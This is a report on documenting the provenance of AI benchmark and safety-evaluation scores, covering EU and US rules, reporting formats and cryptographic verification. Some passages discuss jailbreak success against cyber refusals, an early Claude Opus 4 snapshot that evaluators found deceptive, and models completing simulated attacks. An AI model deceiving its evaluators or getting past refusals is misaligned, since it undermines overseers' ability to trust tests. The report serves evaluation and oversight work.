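Multiplying the two results doesn't give the risk of a successful attack. Suppose an attack required five disallowed requests, and each try at a request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through. With one try at each, the chance of all five succeeding would be about four in a million. With ten tries at each, it would be 7%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a jailbreak that works once will often work again, and monitoring may stop the attacker earlier, so the refusal rate alone is compatible with very different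 levels of risk.

The figure is also for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9 reports that, according to what OpenAI told *The Guardian*, the institute tested a pre-deployment version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber requests. A policymaker would need a new refusal rate for the launched version, and another for the less restricted version that OpenAI offers to approved security users.

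More realistic tests can cause harm. OpenAI lists an earlier evaluation by the institute among several that led to incidents. The institute had left internet access on so that the models could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Turning it off for the Astra test was safer, but probably made the results less informative about the models' full abilities.

### What European law requires

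The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models must evaluate the models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act also requires these developers to document their evaluation methods and results, and to give this documentation to the authorities on request.

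The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. In a statement published with the code, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act (European Commission). Developers have a strong reason to sign, because regulators will treat adherence to the code as evidence of compliance. Those that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

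The code's elicitation rule addresses the difference between a threshold test and a product test. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will normally use the model. They might allow more computing power, add tools, or fine-tune the model for the test. Testing only the default product would not satisfy this rule.

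Signatories must also write a Safety and Security Model Report before release and update it as risks change, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the report should describe the versions the developer offers and how their safeguards differ. It should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can examine more than the score. It should also include any reports by outside evaluators, or explain why the developer used none. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the original safety case, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

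These reports go to the Commission's AI Office. Developers only have to publish a summary, and only where needed to assess or reduce serious risks. So an official may be able to find out which version produced a score, while a buyer, journalist or rival cannot.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. In the report, the developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It can publish this information in a system card instead of a separate report.

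A developer could comply without naming the checkpoint, the harness or the reasoning effort. It also chooses how to determine when a modification is substantial, and sets this out in a safety framework that it must publish.

| | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Voluntary | In force |
| Tested version | Not specified | Report describes the versions on offer | Not specified |
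| Elicitation | State-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing | Must match likely misusers and expected use | Not specified |
| Later changes | Keep documentation up to date | Update the report, sometimes before release | New report after a substantial modification |
| Outside checks | Not required | Required, with exceptions | Report how far outsiders were involved |

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later tuning. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than this. If Anthropic counts operations as the statute does, California does not require a transparency report for those models, even the ones that advanced the frontier. The EU presumes serious risk starting at 10^25 operations, so its rules probably cover more of them.

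New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for third parties to replicate their tests, a stronger provenance rule than anything in California's SB 53. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law. A California-style duty to publish summaries would not normally give an outsider enough detail to repeat a test.

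Neither state requires a developer to let outsiders test its model before release. Britain's institute also depends on companies' cooperation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the two companies would not give the institute their new models. OpenAI gave it GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but a regulator cannot rely on tests that a company may decline.

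### NIST's guidance

NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is more useful on provenance than the American laws. NIST recommends that evaluators decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, document how they ran it, estimate the uncertainty, and limit their claims to what the results support. An evaluator who followed this advice would have to state whether a cyber score described the model's full ability or that of the public product.

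NIST issued AI 800-2 as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary, and a final version would be too. It could still have some indirect legal effect in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks. A developer could be asked why it had ignored a well-known federal guide, though the law would not require it to adopt every recommendation.

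### When results from an earlier checkpoint still apply

Long safety tests often have to begin before a developer has finished the model. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The dates don't show whether OpenAI changed the weights in between. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 that autumn used an early snapshot.

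OpenAI's system card for o1, from December 2024, is an older but unusually clear example of how to disclose which version of a model was tested. It says that OpenAI used a "near-final checkpoint" for its danger-threshold tests and for outside red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Other safety tests used the released version. OpenAI explained that the later changes had mainly made the model better at following instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied.

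Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a case in which the tested model differed from the released one. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot and found so much deceptive behaviour that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic then changed the model and relied on its own tests of the final version. Apollo's result helped to find the problem, but it would have been misleading as a description of the released model.

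Whether an old result still applies depends partly on what the test measured. If an early checkpoint can do a dangerous task, it is prudent to assume the released model can too, because a little more tuning seldom removes an ability completely. The released model may also succeed at a task the early checkpoint failed. Refusals and deceptive behaviour need retesting even after modest tuning, because the tuning is often meant to change them.

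Regulators who rely on a model's old failure can underestimate what a newer checkpoint can do. The AI Security Institute reported that one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Chance could explain that increase, because two equally able checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. An official who relied on the older result would have thought that this attack was beyond the model.

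A short run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that fails ten independent attempts could still have a success rate as high as 26%. At that rate, it would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

Under the EU code, a developer can avoid parts of the full assessment, including outside evaluation, if it shows that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The provenance of those scores is therefore legally important, because a more dangerous model could appear to qualify if the developer ran the old model in a strong harness and the new one in a weak harness.

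### Can consumer-protection law reach a misleading score?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a misleading benchmark score, at least when a company uses the score to sell a product. The claim must be likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, but the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

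In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had built the underlying model to classify academic writing, and that the detector was only 53% accurate on general text. Workado agreed to an order that bars it from making such claims without reliable evidence. The case resembles a provenance failure because the advertised accuracy did not apply to the kind of text many customers would check.

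A 2024 settlement in Texas deals more directly with test methods. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI system for summarising patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied breaking the law, but agreed that if it advertised such a measure, it would either disclose what the measure meant and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check the claim.

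Neither case involved a frontier model or a public leaderboard. A case over the Llama 4 Maverick rating would be harder to win, because Meta stated in the same sentence as the score that it belonged to an "experimental chat version". The FTC would have to show that customers were still likely to be misled, and that the difference affected their choice. A launch table that explains a special set-up only in a distant footnote might be easier to challenge, since the FTC does not accept that fine print corrects a misleading headline.

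SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer might break this rule if it knowingly presented the public product's refusals as proof that the underlying model could not carry out a cyberattack. An inflated coding score would normally fall under consumer-protection law instead.

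## What information should accompany a score?

A published score should come with a record of which system the evaluator tested, how the test worked, who ran it, and how they chose the figure to publish. Recording sixteen items would have exposed the failures described so far, or at least made them easier to notice, and most items take a few words. None of the five reporting formats compared below covers all sixteen.

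### The minimum record

| Item to record | Case it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Llama 4 Maverick's Arena rating, which belonged to an unreleased version |
| Access route and test dates | The Claude Code memory bug of spring 2026, which did not affect the API |
| System prompt | Claude Code's temporary limit of 25 words between tool calls |
| Reasoning effort | A GPT-5.6 Sol score from a level that customers could not buy |
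| Harness and its version | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, printed beside Sol's 7.8% |
| Tools and internet access | Opus 4.8 looking up existing fixes in SWE-bench Pro |
| Attempts and selection rule | Grok 3's consensus of 64 answers, compared with rivals' single answers |
| Test version and subset | Grok 4.6's scores of 26% and 88% on two versions of Terminal-Bench |
| Grader | Gemma 4's 100%, based on two readable answers out of 1,000 |
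| Number of items and uncertainty | Astra's hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, on a test of unstated size |
| Fallback rate | Opus 4.8 answering GPQA Diamond questions for Fable 5 |
| Cost or computing budget | o3's 25% on FrontierMath, against 10% in a later outside test |
| Who ran the test | Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score in OpenAI's table, which has no stated source |
| Other runs made | Meta's 27 private variants on Arena |
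| Public availability, with safeguards | Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, for work the launched version refuses to do |
| Log of revisions | OpenAI's edits to five benchmarks on the day of Astra's launch |

An evaluator who doesn't know a detail about the test setup should write "unknown". If the tools field is blank, a reader can't tell whether the model had no tools or nobody recorded them. Listing reasoning effort as "default" is also not enough, because developers change their defaults.

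Every score in a comparison needs its own record of the test set-up. If a note describes only the new model's set-up, readers have to guess how the evaluator tested the other models.

An incomplete record can still be useful if researchers disclose the gaps. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) tested 18 models for repetitive writing. They disclose that they kept no overall record of timestamps, temperatures or random seeds, so nobody can regenerate the same texts. But they recorded how they reached each model. Seven, including the models with the best and worst scores, did not come through the developer's own API. Readers therefore know that a host's settings may have affected both ends of the ranking. They also published all 19,928 texts, so anyone can score them again.

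### Five reporting formats and who uses them

- STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for developers' reports on tests of chemical and biological danger. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, designed it for the developers who write these reports and the outsiders who review them.
- The Every Eval Ever schema is a common file format for results from any source. Researchers, evaluators and leaderboard operators can add files to a shared database, which holds about 229,000 results according to EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*.
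- Evaluation Cards display those results together with information about the benchmarks and models. Researchers get a detailed view, and policymakers and other non-specialists get a plainer one.
- Hugging Face's result files put scores on a model's page, where people see them when choosing a model to download. Anyone can submit a file.
- Inspect is testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It automatically writes a log of each run for the evaluator, as UK AISI's *Log Files* explains.

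The table compares what each format provides for. Evaluation Cards share a column with Every Eval Ever because they take their data on test runs from its files.

| Item | STREAM | Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards | Hugging Face file | Inspect log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Requested | Name required | Implied by the model's page | Name recorded |
| Access route | Not listed | Optional | Free-text notes | Recorded |
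| Test date | Not listed | Optional | Optional | Recorded |
| Prompt and settings | Requested | Optional | Free-text notes | Recorded |
| Harness and tools | Requested as part of elicitation | Testing software required, tools optional | Free-text notes | Recorded |
| Test version or subset | Requested if it differs from the usual test | Optional | Test required, revision optional | Recorded |
| Grader | Requested | Optional | Described for the benchmark, not the run | Recorded |
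| Items, runs and uncertainty | Requested | Optional | Free-text notes | Recorded |
| Safeguards or fallback | Safeguards requested | Free-text details | Free-text notes | Can log refusals |
| Cost | Not listed | Reported inconsistently | Free-text notes | Token counts |
| Who ran the test | Not listed | Required | Submitter shown | Named only for later edits |
| Other runs | Alternative conditions requested | Only if someone submits them | Only if someone submits them | Only if the evaluator publishes their logs |
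| Revisions | Not listed | Corrections kept | File history | Score edits kept |

Inspect produces the fullest record because the software fills it in automatically, saving the settings and every question, answer and grade. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log can also record who changed a setting during a run, when and why. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* adds that the log identifies the revision of the test's code.

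An Inspect log covers only what the test software sent and received. If a developer moved an alias to a new checkpoint, the log might show the same name before and after. Inspect also saves the request IDs that several large providers assign. A provider could use these to look up which model answered, if it kept its own records and was willing to share them.

Every Eval Ever has fields for most of these items, but contributors often have nothing to put in them. Batzner and colleagues found that the company or service hosting the model was missing or unknown in 98% of entries. Most of the database's results come from research papers, and a volunteer who copies a score from a paper can't recover a setting the paper omits. The schema deliberately accepts incomplete files, which is sensible for old results because a strict rule would exclude nearly all of them. Evaluators running new tests have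 less excuse for leaving fields blank.

Evaluation Cards help readers see which part of a test a score refers to. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH. The card shows that this is accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The cards may be less reliable on model versions. Reuel and colleagues list "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as different names for the same model, but the first is an alias and the second is a snapshot, so merging them could combine scores from different versions.

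The Hugging Face format is the easiest to fill in but also to misread. If a submitter gives no date, Hugging Face uses the upload time, which could be months after the test. A model's owner can also hide results on the model's page, so an unflattering independent score may not appear there. The EvalEval Coalition's converter links the Hugging Face score to the full Every Eval Ever file and flags any conflict with a score already on the page. It currently handles four benchmarks.

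STREAM is the only one of the five that explicitly requires developers to state which safeguards were active. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to three reports published before the checklist existed. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols. For their best-documented tests, the Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. No report fully described its elicitation methods.

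One example shows why a record should include the answer format. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later required models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the easier format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But a reader who didn't know how much the format mattered would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

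An evaluator can combine several formats with little extra work by running a test in Inspect, converting the log to an Every Eval Ever file and linking to it from Hugging Face. The combined record would still have no standard place for the fallback rate, and it would not reveal runs the evaluator chose not to publish.

### An audit trail for the test

A complete record of a run is of limited use if the test itself is faulty. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, and what unstated requirements the grading imposed. It would also include checks for leaked questions and a second score on any cleaner subset.

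Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and stopped recommending in February 2026. OpenAI suggested SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July after finding that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. OpenAI did not publish a list of the broken tasks.

Without that list, nobody can properly correct the old scores. The top model had reached 80.3% on the public part. If it passed all the broken tasks, it solved (80.3 − 30)/70, or 72%, of the sound ones. If it passed only about a third of the broken tasks, it solved all the sound ones. Its corrected score could therefore be anywhere from 72% to 100%, a range wide enough to change most rankings.

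Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal test, Expert-SWE, but published nothing about what the test contained or how it had checked the tasks. An audit trail would help with such a test, but it would not have shown that Meta had entered a special build on Arena. So a published score needs both a record of the run and an audit of the test. The benchmark's owner can publish the audit once, and every evaluator can link to it.

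### A record for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%

ARC Prize documents its ARC-AGI-3 results better than most evaluators do. The table gives the minimum record for those results, taken from ARC Prize's results post and earlier documents and from OpenAI's launch post.

| Item | Public information | Left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra | Snapshot or checkpoint |
| Access route and dates | OpenAI's Responses API; published 3 September 2026 | Dates of the run |
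| System prompt | | Not in the results post |
| Reasoning effort | High | |
| Harness | Provider Adapter, with retained reasoning and compaction | Version |
| Tools | None supplied, under ARC Prize's policy | Any that OpenAI's interface used out of sight |
| Attempts and selection | One run at each of six effort levels; 99.9% was the highest score | |
| Test version and subset | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | Revision of the games |
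| Grader | Software that compares the number of moves with people's | |
| Items and uncertainty | 55 games | Margin of error |
| Fallback rate | | Not stated |
| Cost | $18,817 | |
| Who ran the test | ARC Prize | |
| Other runs | Results for all 12 combinations of harness and effort | Any unpublished trial runs |
| Public availability | OpenAI launched Astra on the day of publication | Whether the tested and launched versions were identical |
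| Log of revisions | | None in the results post |

Some of the missing details are less serious than others. ARC Prize's testing software is public, so a programmer could probably find the system prompt there. The fallback rate was probably zero, since a puzzle game contains little that a safety filter would flag, but ARC Prize could have stated the rate in one line.

The other adapter runs partly make up for the missing margin of error. The six scores average 98.3%, so a reader who wants a typical result should quote about 98%.

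The missing snapshot is the most serious gap. If OpenAI later changes the model sold as GPT-6 Astra, nobody outside the company can tell from this record whether the 99.9% belongs to the old or new version.

### How much to trust a record

The developer's own statement is the weakest evidence for a record. Arena relies on one when a developer confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Such statements can still be valuable, because only the developer knows some facts, such as how many checkpoints it tried. A precise statement is more useful than a vague one because outsiders can try to disprove it, as when a company states that it tested a named snapshot at high effort.

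Published logs let outsiders check the questions, answers and grades. Batzner and colleagues compared official records from HELM, a long-running evaluation project, with their own reruns of three models. On one reasoning test, the official record for the open model Pythia contained empty answers, which had all scored zero. In the rerun, the model wrote real answers and scored low, but above zero. A reader who saw only the official score would have mistaken a software fault for a complete lack of ability. But logs can't show that the evaluator published every run, and someone can alter a log before publishing it.

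An independent rerun is better evidence that a developer's score is achievable, because the tester doesn't depend on the developer's files. It has to happen while the model is available. It measures the service on the day of the rerun, so if the result differs, the original claim may have been false or the developer may have changed the model since. A rerun can't show how many private attempts preceded the original score.

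Technical proof can show whether a particular model produced a particular answer, but not whether the harness was suitable, the grader was right, or the published result was typical. For the 99.9% score, a statement from OpenAI identifying the snapshot, along with ARC Prize's independent run and complete logs, would be more informative than a mathematical proof alone.

### File hashes and signed logs

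A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file almost always produces a different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. If an evaluator publishes a log's hash on the day of a test, anyone who later receives the log can check whether it has changed. Calculating a hash takes very little computing time. Every Eval Ever can store a hash for the file containing a model's individual answers.

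A hash can identify a set of weights without revealing them. Anyone can download an open model's weights, calculate their hash and compare it with the one in a test record. The developer of a closed model can also publish a hash, but outsiders have no file to compare it with.

A digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. *AEX* (2026) proposes adding signed statements to models' API responses. It also uses hash chaining, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. An evaluator could use the same method to show that it had not deleted a bad run from its records, although it could still have done other runs without recording them in the chain.

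Neither method guarantees that a statement is true. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt comes from the provider, whose honesty is in doubt. A provider could sign a receipt for Astra while serving a cheaper model. The signature would only make it harder for the provider to deny its claim later.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a hash of the software loaded there. A customer can compare this hash with the one the developer published. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the method as fast, but users have to trust the chip's maker and the design of the protected area. Song adds that the method depends on particular graphics chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic serves some Claude requests on TPUs, so it could not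 cover all its traffic this way.

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in the chip. The provider publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the model's weights without revealing them. After the model produces an answer, the provider calculates a proof that the model with those weights produced it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof in a few seconds or less. Arena could check that a closed model was identical to the public version by requiring both to match the same commitment.

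The main obstacle is how long the proof takes to produce. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues cite 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens on a single data-centre chip. At that rate, proving a million tokens, Epoch AI's limit for one FrontierMath problem, would take about four and a half days. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, which would reduce the time to about five hours. The two systems differ in security and number formats, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The leading closed models are probably much larger than either of these models.

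Many proof systems also convert the model's calculations to whole numbers, so the proof applies to a slightly different model from the one customers use. Song's system avoids this by leaving the normal service unchanged and checking a random sample of its calculations afterwards. If a share σ of the calculations is wrong and the system checks k of them, then

chance of catching the error = 1 − (1 − σ)^k

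Ten checks have a 99.9% chance of finding an error if half the calculations are wrong, but only a 65% chance if a tenth are. Song uses hundreds of checks because a dishonest provider could keep trying until the sample missed the wrong calculations. Even so, at the default settings a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering this limit to a tenth of the tokens would require 2,073 checks instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work.

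The prototype takes seven and a half minutes to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Song has also tested parts of the method on models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The first version doesn't cover text from other models, such as summaries of long conversations, unless the provider makes a separate commitment for each one. That could matter for a run like Astra's, which relied on compaction, and for any service in which filters pass requests to a second model.

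People who have the weights can use methods that take less computation. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes TOPLOC, in which a host saves compact hashes of the model's internal activity. A checker with the same weights can then detect a change of model, prompt or numerical precision. The developer of an open model could check its hosts this way, but customers of a closed model can't, because they don't have the weights.

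### Secrets, private questions and cost

Developers can publish most of the minimum record without revealing much to competitors, though they may reasonably want to hide their system prompts and unreleased checkpoints. A rival learns nothing valuable from the date of a test or the number of attempts, and a code name is enough to show whether two scores came from the same checkpoint.

When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend sharing them with an independent third party, such as a government institute, and printing its statement in the report. They were mainly concerned about information that could help people misuse a model, but the same arrangement would work for trade secrets. An auditor could compare hashes of the tested weights and those used in the public service, then publish only whether they matched. Readers would still have to trust the auditor,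 and they would learn very little from the words "independently reviewed" alone, so the statement should specify what the auditor checked.

Evaluators who keep test questions private should still publish the rest of the record. Artificial Analysis marks tests that make up 60% of its current Intelligence Index as private, but still publishes the number of tasks, the number of runs and the scoring method for each. Reed and colleagues suggest releasing one sample question, with dangerous details removed if necessary. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. One sample would have helped readers tell whether the test measured memory for facts or the ability to plan.

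Cost is a stronger objection to rerunning tests than to recording them. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the Every Eval Ever database would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Inspect already writes its logs automatically, and its newer storage format makes typical agent logs about a tenth of their former size. A small developer that can't afford repeated runs can still record the settings of the one run it made.

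Evaluators can also estimate some of the uncertainty without rerunning anything. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times. For a score of 59%, the standard error is between 3.5 and 6 points, depending on how consistently the model passes or fails the same task. Evaluators could calculate the exact figure from the results for each task.

### False records and unread details

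A developer willing to mislead readers about a score could also falsify the record that accompanies it. In that case, a record helps mainly by replacing vague claims with specific ones that others can test. An auditor could request the logs for a few randomly chosen scores, so that a developer would not know in advance which claims would be checked.

The list of other runs is the hardest item to check, because an outsider has no obvious way to find a run that nobody published. Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing a plan before the test that states how many versions they will try and how they will choose among them. Evaluation Cards have a field for a link to such a plan, but Reuel and colleagues found it empty for all 635 benchmarks.

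Another objection is that few people will read sixteen items for every score in a launch table. This is probably true, and it is a good reason to keep the main facts in a short label that people can copy together with the number. For Astra, the label could be:

*ARC-AGI-3 semi-private: 99.9%. GPT-6 Astra, high effort, Provider Adapter, best of six single runs, tested by ARC Prize, September 2026. Best score in the standard harness: 62.7%.*

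Anyone who copied that label into a comparison with Sol would at least see that they needed to check the harness. Specialists can follow a link to the full record.

In interviews for Evaluation Cards, policymakers wanted clear takeaways because they had little time for technical detail. The summary view therefore reports a missing field in a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Participants generally liked the cards, but Reuel and colleagues have not yet systematically tested whether people use them well.

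### What forecasters and policymakers need most

Forecasters most need the test date, the test version, the harness and the rule for choosing the published result, to separate progress in the models from changes in how evaluators test them. Next, they need the cost, because reaching a higher score at ten times the price is a different kind of progress from reaching it at the old price.

Policymakers most need to know exactly which version of the model the evaluator tested, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how hard the evaluator tried to draw out the model's abilities. Without this information, they can't interpret a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. They also need to know who ran the test and whether the public version differs from the tested one. The exact cost matters less for a safety decision, unless the danger depends on how many people could afford to use the ability.
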